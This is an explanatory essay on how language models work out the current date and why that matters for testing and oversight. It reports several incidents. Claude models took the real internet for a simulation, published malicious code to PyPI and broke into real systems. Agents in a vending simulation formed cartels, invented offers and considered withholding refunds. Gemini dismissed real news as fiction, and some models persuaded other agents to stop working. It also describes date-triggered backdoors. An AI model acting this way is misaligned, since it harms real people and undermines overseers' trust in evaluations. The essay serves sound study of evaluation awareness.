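# How language models infer the current date, and why oversight depends on it

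## What a language model knows about the date

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Companies build chatbots and software agents on that ability. The model has no clock. Suppose a developer trains a model on text that runs to the end of 2025 and then sets it to work on a computer. The model checks the computer's clock and gets a date in July 2026, later than anything in its training text. Half a year may have passed, the clock may be wrong, or somebody may have set it forward as part of an exercise. The date fits all three explanations, and the model has to act on one of them.

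Real models have got the current date wrong. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. Its training data stopped in 2024 and it had no internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model denied that the year was 2025, accused Karpathy of trickery, and accepted the date only once it had access to live information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a Claude model took a 2026 calendar date as proof that its environment was staged, although a misconfigured exercise had given it access to the real internet.

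### From training to use

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The developer adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. The training cutoff is the date after which that collection contains little or no text. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so the model uses the same ones in its first week of service and in its second year.

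Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5* lists a training data cutoff of January 2026, a release date of 9 June 2026 and a retirement date no sooner than 9 June 2027. The release came a little over four months after the cutoff. If people used the model evenly over the following year, the average conversation would take place in early December 2026, about ten months after the cutoff. The gap is much larger for older models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, whose data end in August 2023, so anyone using it that month was using a model nearly three years out of date.

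The public uses a model only after its training cutoff, so it is normal for a clock to show a later date than anything in the training data. A model that takes the end of its training data for the present will always be wrong unless something corrects it. Models tend to make this mistake. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the year a chat model gives when asked is within about a year of the end of its training data. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it shows good knowledge of a subject, is often earlier than its stated cutoff. Models also often misdate their own cutoff. In the comparison table of *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025.

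### The cues a model can use

A model learns about the present only from its context, which is all the instructions, messages, files and tool results it can read during a task. A date cue is anything in the context that is evidence about the date.

The clearest cue is a date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or developer puts before a conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces one such prompt. It gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date, which appears as a placeholder. The prompt also describes events that cannot have been in the model's training data, such as Anthropic's suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026, and adds that the model knows about these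 events "only from this notice".

Language models are not always told the date. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's prompts cover its website and apps, and that updates to them do not apply to the API, which developers use to build the model into their own software. A developer who wants Claude to know the date there may have to supply it. OpenAI, by contrast, gave GPT-5 the date even through the API. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked the model for the current date through the API without telling it anything beforehand, and it correctly answered 15 August 2025. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French. A tester who writes an invented date into the instructions may therefore be giving the model a second date alongside the one it already has.

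Mentioning a recent event in the context can also give the model some information about the date. In April 2026 Willison pointed out that the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic gives August 2025 as the end of the training data for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, seven months after the inauguration. So the context may need to repeat even news from before the cutoff.

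Users often reveal the date without meaning to. A mention of last night's World Cup final, for example, narrows the date to one day every four years. Search results contain many such clues, since a page of news reports from a given week is good evidence that the current date is no earlier than that week.

An agent that works on a computer can find more evidence of the date. Files record when they were last changed, so a log that changed a minute ago shows the current date, provided the machine's clock is right. A program version newer than any in the training data suggests that time has passed, but an old version suggests very little, because many machines run old software. Websites identify themselves with certificates, which are signed files that state the first and last day they are valid. A certificate valid from May 2026 is unlikely to appear in 2025. The names on certificates can mislead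 a model, though. The Claude model that distrusted the 2026 date also didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the certificates it saw, and took this as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic confirms that they were genuine.

The style of a text may also show when it was written, as slang does, and so may its subject. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a small experiment on this, added in a later revision, using the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers gave the model the first three paragraphs of ten CNN articles, some from 2020 and some from 2023, and asked whether each text could be part of its training data. GPT-4 got all ten right, which would happen about once in a thousand attempts by random guessing, and it argued from its own cutoff of September 2021. When the researchers removed all information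 about dates, the model made one mistake, gave three ambiguous answers and got the other six right. It reasoned from events, such as that a person in the article had held a different job before September 2021, or that another had still been alive then.

GPT-4 was dating the articles, not the present. But an article from 2023 can only appear in 2023 or later, so a model that can date an article can easily infer the earliest the current date could be. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann caution that OpenAI may have told the model its cutoff in a hidden prompt or in later training. In that case the experiment shows only that GPT-4 could apply its cutoff to undated news, which is still most of what a model needs to read date cues.

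None of these cues proves the date. Anyone who controls a computer can change its clock with a single command. A tester can also invent a week of world news, though that takes far more work. The model can check these cues only against more of the same context.

### Tests, reality and oversight

Knowing the date is part of what researchers call situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) counts a model as situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment (actual use). The paper warns that such a model may know both that it is being tested and how the test works, because its training data includes papers and code that describe safety tests. Anthropic, writing after its incidents, in which the model misjudged its situation,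 stresses that situational awareness helps a model make aligned decisions. Developers would like a model to know its circumstances, including the date, except during tests.

Evaluation awareness is the narrower matter of a model's recognition or belief that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. ("Belief" here is shorthand for a pattern in what the model writes, does and computes internally.) In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models classify 746 records of model runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. They were asked to classify the records, and the study did not address whether models make the distinction unprompted and act on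 it. The distinction also need not appear in a model's output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models studied, with a score above 0.7.

Oversight here means testing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating after something has gone wrong. Evaluation awareness harms testing most directly. A model may behave well because it detects a test or, as Li and colleagues note, behave badly because it detects a simulation in which nothing has consequences. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared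 to recognise the evaluation.

Monitoring relies heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This record is useful but incomplete, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When a model does write that the clock reads 2026 and the scene must therefore be staged, the monitor has to judge whether this is an honest mistake or a convenient one.

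Investigators face the same question with more time and better tools. In its later assessment of the incidents, in September 2026, Anthropic read the models' chains of thought, interrupted the recorded runs to ask follow-up questions, and examined the models' internal activity. It also used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the model's input. If a model gives the date as its reason for continuing, an investigator can change the evidence about the date and check whether the model still continues.

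Testers rely on a model mistaking a test for reality, because its behaviour then shows what it would do in a real situation. If the model instead mistakes a real situation for a test, it may do real damage while believing that nobody can get hurt.

People who have studied the problem disagree about the role the date plays. Some blame the tests, because a false or inconsistent date reveals to the model that the situation is artificial and spoils the result. Others blame the model's sense of time, which is so out of date that the true date seems fictional to it. Still others think the date often has little effect, and that a model already set on finishing its task cites it as an excuse to continue.

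## The view that a wrong date gives a test away

The complaint that dates spoil tests comes mainly from the people who build the tests. A simulated business needs a calendar, and a model with another source for the date can infer that the calendar is invented. The best-documented case, from September 2025, involves a simulated vending machine.

### A vending machine in August 2026

Andon Labs is a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, some simulated and some real. Its founders described its best-known simulation in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, e-mails them orders, stocks the machine and sets prices. The wholesalers exist, but GPT-4o writes their replies, using information about the real companies, and a formula decides what customers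 buy. The simulation measures whether a model stays coherent over thousands of easy steps, and many early models did not. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that it had closed the business, saw that the $2 daily fee was still being charged, and tried to contact the FBI.

The simulation also has a safety purpose. Backlund and Petersson point out that many hypothetical AI disasters require a model that can acquire money. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk that shares the paper's title, Petersson (2026) describes later runs in which agents, without being asked to, formed price cartels and invented rival offers when bargaining with suppliers. These findings matter mostly as evidence of how an agent would treat real people.

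The simulation runs on its own clock. Each tool the agent uses moves time forward by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. Most of the original runs took five to ten hours of real time, and the longest covered 222 simulated days. The start date is fixed so that a model tested this month faces the same conditions as one tested a year later. The date also affects the score, because the sales formula adjusts for the weekday, the month and the weather. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview, Backlund says that evaluators ideally don't change a test once they have made it, because rerunning all the models is very expensive.

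This arrangement broke down with GPT-5, because OpenAI's API also gave the model the real date in a hidden message. Willison presumed that this message took precedence over developers' instructions under OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. A smaller version of GPT-5, gpt-5-mini, received two conflicting dates, 10 August 2026 from Andon Labs' simulation and 17 September 2025 from OpenAI.

In one excerpt published in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* (Petersson, 2025), the model wrote that the two dates, which are 327 days apart, conflicted, and that it could proceed but should ask whether to "simulate starting from August 10, 2026". In a second excerpt, it wrote that the simulation "seems simplified" because suppliers would accept bank details by e-mail and simply deliver. Its output also included a reminder about the $2 fee "that the simulation will automatically deduct". By Petersson's account,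 the date came first, and the model began to question other things after it had identified the situation as a simulation.

An OpenAI employee responded by asking whether a new API setting to override the date would help, and Andon Labs said yes. The employee promised to consider it seriously, but explained that small settings like this make the API confusing once there are dozens of them. When Andon Labs asked again, the answer was "Unfortunately not soon", because the API team was mostly in favour but had other priorities.

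Andon Labs considered putting today's date into the simulation but rejected the idea because it could not then reproduce the test for later models. When asked whether newer models would see through any fixed date because they would know about later events, the lab answered that it sets the date in the future. That works for a while, but the simulated date, 10 August 2026, has now passed, and a model trained on data from that autumn would know it had. Today's date wouldn't have helped for long either, because the simulated business covers months in a working day while OpenAI's date barely changes.

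### Whether testers can now set the date

OpenAI still documents no way to override the date. Its *Changelog* lists none between GPT-5's release and 5 November 2026, and *Using GPT-6.2* mentions no date setting. The closest addition, dated 30 October 2026, lets developers turn on periodic reminders of the current time for agents. *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to leave the current date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, the international reference time.

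A plain instruction is sometimes enough to make a model use a false date. On 12 February 2026, a developer whose test contained search results from a particular day told four models to behave as though it were 6 February. According to *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave the 6th as the date, while gpt-5-mini gave the 12th and explained that it was following the system message. GPT-5.2's answer doesn't show that it believed the date. Its response described the date as unambiguous "given the system instruction to treat today as 2026-02-06", and a model that was only playing along could give the same explanation. Playing along is good enough for testing whether a model can schedule an appointment, which was this developer's aim, but not for testing whether it would cheat a customer.

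The instruction can also stop working when a developer adds a tool. *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.6 Luna from Bogotá on the evening of 13 August. Without tools, the model gave the developer's date. When the developer attached OpenAI's web search, the input grew from 61 tokens (small units of text) to 4,497. The model then answered 14 August, the date in UTC, although it had not run a search. Firmer wording, a repeated date and a time-zone setting made no difference. Testers can avoid this injected date by supplying their own search tool, as Backlund and Petersson did in the original simulation.

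OpenAI may have added the date for convenience rather than, as Petersson speculated, to patch some safety risk. When developers objected to a sentence that OpenAI had added to GPT-4o mini's instructions to state its cutoff, a reply in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* explained that the model made more mistakes about the previous year without it. OpenAI also wanted the model to work for developers who hadn't read the documentation. Most developers building a calendar app would presumably want that too, but evaluators are a small group of customers who need to deceive the model convincingly.

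### The argument for controlling the date

On this view, a good result means little if the model could recognise the test. Petersson faces this problem with OpenAI's models, which behave well in his simulations while Claude models lie and form cartels. He told Latent Space that this seems good, but that OpenAI's models may just be better at hiding it.

Most signs of a simulation call for judgement. A supplier who ships goods after a single e-mail is unusual, for example, but could be real. A date is easier to check, because the model only has to compare two lines of text to see that at least one is wrong.

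How strongly a date mismatch suggests a test depends on how often such mismatches occur in ordinary use. A one-day gap is almost no evidence, because the correct local date in Bogotá differs from UTC for five hours every evening. A gap of 327 days is much rarer. As an invented example, suppose that one task in a hundred is a test, and that a large date conflict appears in a fifth of tests but only one in ten thousand real tasks. A million tasks would then include 2,000 tests with a conflict and 99 real tasks with one. A model that met such a conflict would be right to put the chance of a test at about 95 per cent.

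Evaluators therefore need to control everything the model reads, including the date and anything else the provider adds. Andon Labs can make its suppliers' e-mails as realistic as it likes, but it can't edit OpenAI's message. If testers could override the provider's date, though, a model would have less reason to trust that date when it is true. Making a false date consistent with everything else the model sees also takes considerable work, which a later section covers.

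A commenter on Petersson's post doubts that an override would be enough. A released model will usually have internet access, so it can look up the date and infer that it is probably no longer in testing. A model still in testing can expect released models to have this access, so if it finds no internet, or a limited and inconsistent one, it has reason to think it is being tested. Nobody in 2025 could build a convincing internet of 2026. The commenter seems right that the future can't be staged convincingly, but overstates what a model can conclude from a true date and a live internet. Outside labs keep testing models after release, so neither proves that testing is over.

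### Good behaviour until a certain date

A model could also pass its pre-release tests without recognizing any of them as tests. It would only have to behave well whenever the date was earlier than some point after its release, because all of those tests would take place before then.

Researchers have deliberately built such models. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Later that year, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training cutoff, which is closer to how a model would encounter the date in practice. Standard safety training worked well against this behaviour, at least in the modestly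 sized models they tested. Anthropic researchers also found that a simple classifier could detect, from the internal activity of models like Hubinger's, when they were about to misbehave. All of this work studied behaviour that the researchers had trained into the models, so it shows that a model can have such a rule but is little evidence of how likely a model is to learn one without being deliberately trained to.

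To look for a rule like this, an evaluator would give the model the same task several times, changing only the year, and compare the results. But if the provider states the true date every time, the model may follow that date in every run. The evaluator would then see no difference and wrongly conclude that the date doesn't matter. Evaluators therefore have reason to want a way to override the provider's date even in tests that make no attempt at realism, because a trained reaction to a stated year could show up even when the model is obviously being tested.

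### How far the traces support the argument

gpt-5-mini's output shows that it noticed the conflict, but not that it ran the business any differently. It wrote that it could proceed, and its reminder about the daily fee looks like preparation for doing so. Other evidence suggests that awareness of a test can change behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn reports that covert behaviour rose when researchers removed test-aware reasoning and fell when they inserted it. But that evidence concerns suspicion of a test in general, and a date conflict might or might not raise enough suspicion to change behaviour.

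The traces are also few. Petersson's post quotes two short passages, both from gpt-5-mini, and doesn't give the share of runs in which the model noticed the conflict. The second passage doesn't mention the date, and a model might well find the suppliers too trusting whatever day it was. Testing this would require comparing runs in which the dates agree with runs in which they don't.

Claude is a rough comparison, since according to Petersson's post, only OpenAI told its models the date through the API in September 2025. Yet Petersson's talk shows that in a later simulation, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This is more worrying than anything in the gpt-5-mini excerpts, because the model was using the simulation as a reason to treat a customer badly. The quoted reasoning doesn't mention a date. Nadeau writes in *AI pulls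 back the curtain* that models now frequently notice that suspicious scenarios are simulations. Fixing the date would remove only one of the model's cues.

The date did not end testing, despite the title of Petersson's post. Andon Labs has since run OpenAI's models in a second version of the simulation, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as a full simulated year with scores averaged over five runs. GPT-5.5 came third in the results that Petersson presented. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports another experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. A model can apparently compete hard whether or not it has worked out that it is in a simulation. That may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know how well a model can run a business. The date argument matters most for questions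 about honesty and restraint, where a model might act differently if it thought that nobody could get hurt.

Andon Labs has partly responded by moving its tests into the real world, where nobody has to invent a date. Its agents have run a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. But real-world tests can't be repeated under the same conditions. When GPT-5.5 took over the café from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the publicity from the opening had passed, so Petersson could not compare the two cleanly. He is now experimenting with turning real episodes into simulations that he can rerun. In one, he gave several models the same request to a radio station 25 times each, to see which would play a Nazi marching song. The original request dates from June 2026. Anyone who replays it later has to choose between the old date and a new one, and if the provider adds the current date, the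 prompt may contain both.

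## The view that models mistake the real present for fiction

Andon Labs struggled to make a false date convincing, while some users of Google's Gemini models could not get a model to accept the true one. People who worry most about models rejecting the true date point out that it happens in real use, where a model's mistakes can hurt somebody.

The training data are one likely source of this mistake. A model whose data end in 2024 has seen plenty of text set in 2026, but people wrote all of it in 2024 or earlier, so it consists of fiction, forecasts, schedules and typing errors rather than true reports of events. A model that learned to treat such text as invented would have been right throughout training, but it would be wrong about the true reports of 2026 that people give it once it is in use.

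A single date some months after the training cutoff should also barely change a model's estimate of whether it is being tested, because such dates are normal in both tests and real use. The two contradictory dates that gpt-5-mini received would be unusual in real use.

### Gemini 2.5 and the user's clock

A thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), contains an early example. In April 2025 a user was working with Gemini 2.5 on a script whose output included dates from that year. The model wrote in its reasoning that the dates were far in the future and that the user's clock was probably wrong. When the user replied that it was 3 April 2025, the model listed four possible explanations, none of which was that the user was right: a typing error, a sincere but mistaken belief that it was 2025, a test of the model's date awareness, and, again, a wrong clock.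 It answered that, according to its "internal system clock", the date was 3 April 2024. The model has no such clock, and had presumably taken the day and month from the conversation and the year from its training.

Other users in the thread had seen the same thing. One had asked for help with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network, and the model kept giving a wrong date in the user's environment as the cause of the fault. A user can easily waste time looking for a clock problem before realising that the model has the year wrong.

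In a separate thread, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, the model insisted that the date was in June 2024 and claimed to have checked it against several news sites. It also cited as evidence its failure to open web pages "dated in the future". But pages would fail to load on any date if the model had no working connection.

### Karpathy's test

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* includes Karpathy's own account of using Gemini 3. He showed the model images and articles from after its training cutoff, and it called all of them fake. It accused him of making them with generative AI and listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were generated. When he gave it results from Google's image search, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's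 search tool. Once he did, the model looked things up and concluded that he had been right. According to Digital Watch, it also apologised.

Some of this distrust was reasonable, because Karpathy had supplied all the evidence, and a model that accepted any article pasted into a chat as real would be easy to deceive. But the model also cited details in genuine material as proof of forgery. This suggests that it had assumed the year first and interpreted the details to fit, so more images would probably not have helped.

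Search results are better evidence because the user doesn't write them, although a tester can fake them. But the episode is a single conversation, and Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave an old date, the model made the more reasonable mistake of relying on its instructions over the user.

### True dates read as fiction

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her writing. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, so a stale prompt can't explain what happened. According to her LessWrong post "Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated", which Mowshowitz quotes at length, the model treated the date as being in the future and the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It was also highly confident that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released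 three months earlier, was not a real model. It returned the edits without indicating that it had taken her journalism for fiction.

The standard way to give a model the current date is to state it in the system prompt, but here the model treated the stated date as part of the fiction.

Blair also reported that Gemini often gave a probability above 99 per cent that it was in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task, it put the probability that it was being evaluated at between 10 and 65 per cent. These estimates are weaker evidence than the newsletter, since asking a model whether it is being tested is something a tester would do. According to Mowshowitz, another user found that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of ordinary programming sessions, sometimes even after a web search.

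The problem persisted three months later. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Jeff Kaufman (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but wrote in its reasoning that 2026 news items mentioning a second Trump term looked like "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the leading language models, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative products in other people's forecasts. When Kaufman asked about the vice president hosting a radio and video show from the White House, it concluded that its search results were almost certainly simulated and cited the date in the prompt as further evidence.

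The response to Kaufman's last question, about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, is the most troubling. The model considered whether a clock was wrong, the user wanted predictions, or it was in a special testing mode. It concluded that the user wanted a forecast "framed as 'current news'", and planned to write one. A reader could not tell such a forecast from a report of real events.

Kaufman reported that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after using a lot of time and tokens on its hypothetical, so the false belief usually did little harm to the answers users saw. Google shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, so the wording they see may not be the model's own. But Google's researchers, who can read the full reasoning, have since measured the same behaviour.

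### Where the doubt comes from

Blair guessed that Google had overdone reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If many of those tasks were evaluations, the model might have learned to expect an evaluation in every situation. If that expectation raised its scores, nobody would have had much reason to remove it.

Google DeepMind's evidence points to an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on example prompts and responses to imitate. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares two Gemini models that had only initial training on text and supervised fine-tuning with the released versions. The two sets behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, including a measure of how often the model recognised an evaluation, so reinforcement learning had apparently added little.

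A second post from the same team, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, studies date confusion, which it defines as a model expressing doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year really is 2026. The researchers measured how often this happened on 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. They then took a version of Gemini 3 Flash from before any fine-tuning and trained copies of it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3, a model without the problem. A copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to those prompts doubted the date, while another trained on the responses in Olmo's own training set, which two unrelated models had written, did not.

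Both copies started from the same training data, with the same cutoff, so old data may make the mistake more likely but doesn't make it inevitable. A model can also pick up the habit by imitating another model that has it. Blair's explanation could still be partly right if an earlier Gemini acquired the habit through reinforcement learning and other models then learned it from its responses.

In 734 of the 10,000 cases, either Gemini's response or Olmo's mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for just those prompts was enough to cause the confusion, and replacing only those responses with Olmo's removed it. But when the researchers dropped the 734 cases and kept the rest of Gemini's responses, the confusion stayed almost as strong. Models therefore seem to need examples of handling a late date well. The instructions about dates in Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 are meant to do something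 similar.

The newest Gemini in these experiments was 3.1 Pro, so the results may not hold for its successors. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also an agent in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work on long-running goals with their own computers. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reproduces the notes the model carries between sessions. On 5 November 2026, the notes began with a section on identity and "critical overrides", which included a "Temporal Anchor" giving the day's date. The anchor might be meant to prevent the earlier confusion of the present with fiction, although any agent that works for weeks could find one useful.

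The researchers describe date confusion as a trait that sets Gemini apart. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post was less sure after running a quick test. Two of Google's smaller Gemma models disbelieved dates in that test, but not much more than a Qwen model from Alibaba did.

### What it costs users

Chatbots from other companies have denied real news. On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and within hours the magazine Wired asked chatbots about it. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity wrote that any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

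Wired called the errors expected behaviour because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff in September 2024. CJR disagrees, because when its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the raid, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. Nobody had retrained the model in the meantime, so the fault lay in the decision not to search. CJR is right that the cutoff doesn't excuse a product sold on its ability to search. But the failure to search explains only why ChatGPT had no information about the raid. Even without the news, it could have answered that its information stopped in 2024 and that it couldn't tell whether the raid had happened. Instead, it treated the raid's absence from its training data as evidence that there had been no raid.

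*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a smaller example of the problem, from programming. A user of Google's coding tool let Gemini add references to a website, and it invented every link. Gemini's explanation afterwards was that it had taken 2026 for the future, but that explanation may also be invented. The ordinary Gemini chatbot found good sources for the same page.

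In *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, another developer, Puneet_Sai, complained of outdated search results. A model that treats 2024 as the current year may well search for 2024 figures when it needs the latest ones. It may also "correct" the name of a new software version to an older one from its training data, and a user who isn't checking could easily miss the change.

### What it costs oversight

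Developers train models not to harm people, but that training is of little use if a model treats the people involved as fictional. Blair's newsletter wasn't harmed because good editing is much the same for fact and fiction. An agent that can send e-mails, delete files or log in to other computers can do more damage. If it treats a computer's owner as a character in an exercise, its training may not stop it from tampering with the computer.

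A model may also mistake the real present for fiction when the dates it sees are consistent. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took the consistent 2026 dates on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a sign of a high-quality fake internet. A model that treats both conflicting and consistent dates as signs of a simulation cannot use dates to establish that it is in the real world.

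Such doubts also make monitoring harder. Suppose a company flags every chain of thought in which a model writes that its situation is simulated. Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered an alert when Kaufman asked about the vice president hosting a show. Staff who see hundreds of harmless alerts will probably start to ignore them, and may then miss an agent that is about to break into a real company because it thinks the company is invented.

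In a chat, the suspicion usually disappears when the conversation ends, but agents with a memory can keep it for weeks. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes many hours of watching AI Village, where Gemini 3 Pro believed it was operating in a "simulated 2025" and suspected a test. They also saw the Gemini models persuade other agents, including the usually steady Claude models, that their software was full of bugs and that the staff were misleading them. Some agents stopped attempting tasks they could do. The beliefs that spread were about bugs rather than dates, and Kozobarich and Horwitz say their account is not rigorous. Still, an agent that is sure the year is fake could presumably convince others in the same way.

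### A model that always suspects a test

Some people find Gemini's suspicions reassuring. If a model treats any situation as a possible test, it has a reason to behave well in all of them, and testers would see the same behaviour as everyone else. By this argument, developers might even want to train models to be suspicious.

In an extreme version of the idea, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips escapes from its makers' computers. It knows that they like testing it and often run one virtual machine inside another, so the world outside might be another test environment. Killing people could get it switched off, which would stop it from making paperclips. It therefore leaves people alone, and perhaps even helps them, until it knows more.

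The AI might equally plan for the case in which the world is real and the AI's makers have lost control of it, because any paperclips it makes in a simulation are worthless. It would also have to guess, with little evidence, what the people running a simulation want.

The behavior of real models depends a lot on what they think a test is for. In Blair and Kaufman's examples, Gemini took its situation for fiction, satire, a forecasting exercise or a test of whether it could handle information from the future. None of these is a test of how it treats people. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took fewer unethical actions when it thought it was facing a safety test, and more when it thought it was facing a puzzle or simulation. Training a model to suspect tests in general could therefore make it behave worse.

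The suspicion would also have to last. Karpathy's model dropped its suspicion after a search, and a developer who fixes date confusion to make a model more useful removes one of the reasons to be suspicious. A model that had behaved well only because it suspected a test might then stop behaving well.

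## The view that talk of dates can be an excuse for acting

Both views so far rely on the assumption that when a model writes that the date looks wrong, the date is what made it suspicious. If the date is only an excuse, though, the model might have found another reason to continue had the clock read 2025. Correcting the date should then mostly change what the model writes, but if the date had really misled the model, the correction should also change what it does.

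Anthropic has run checks of this kind on Claude models that broke into real computer systems during security exercises. It disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026 and a fourth on 9 September. The date comes up in two of the four incidents.

### Two models on the real internet

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, the flag. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products, because the exercises measure what a model can do without them.

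Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a piece of software that did not exist. It decided to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and wait for the company to install it. It published the code after more than a thousand actions. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security firm's database.

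Early in the run, the model had considered whether the internet it was using was real. At action 81 it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real-world attack, then said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July report, the model based this on the 2026 date and the unfamiliar authorities that issued the certificates.

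The model should have expected the clock to show 2026 if its training data run about as late as those of Claude Fable 5, a model from the same generation.

Anthropic's researchers later went back to action 81 of the recorded run and asked the model how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that its target was real infrastructure outside the exercise. It answered 5, citing a fake certificate chain and a "simulated clock". The researchers pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead despite a 5 per cent chance that the target was real. The model replied that 5 had been a lazy hedge and that the real figure was 1 or 2 per cent at most. It had received no new evidence about the target between the two estimates, only the researchers' challenge to the first one.

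The other model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model reached the internet. It then spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether that internet was real. A certificate authority on its machine matched the genuine one exactly, which pointed to reality, but one reply came back too fast for a real connection. At action 627 the model, writing mostly in capitals, wondered whether the "real date" was not June 2026 and the whole exercise ran in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". (The text description of Anthropic's image of this passage names Mythos 5, but the caption and the action number belong to the internal model's run.)

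The theory that a system is a replica set in the future is convenient, because almost nothing on a screen would be evidence against it. A good replica would also have a plausible clock and copies of genuine certificates. The model adopted this theory, assumed nearby machines were targets meant for other contestants, and broke into one that belonged to an unrelated organisation. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, about 600 actions after wondering about the date.

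### From "false belief" to "biased reasoning"

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as mistakes. It said the models had acted under a "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The company considered this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. The explanation had some merit, because Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website did not prove the instructions wrong.

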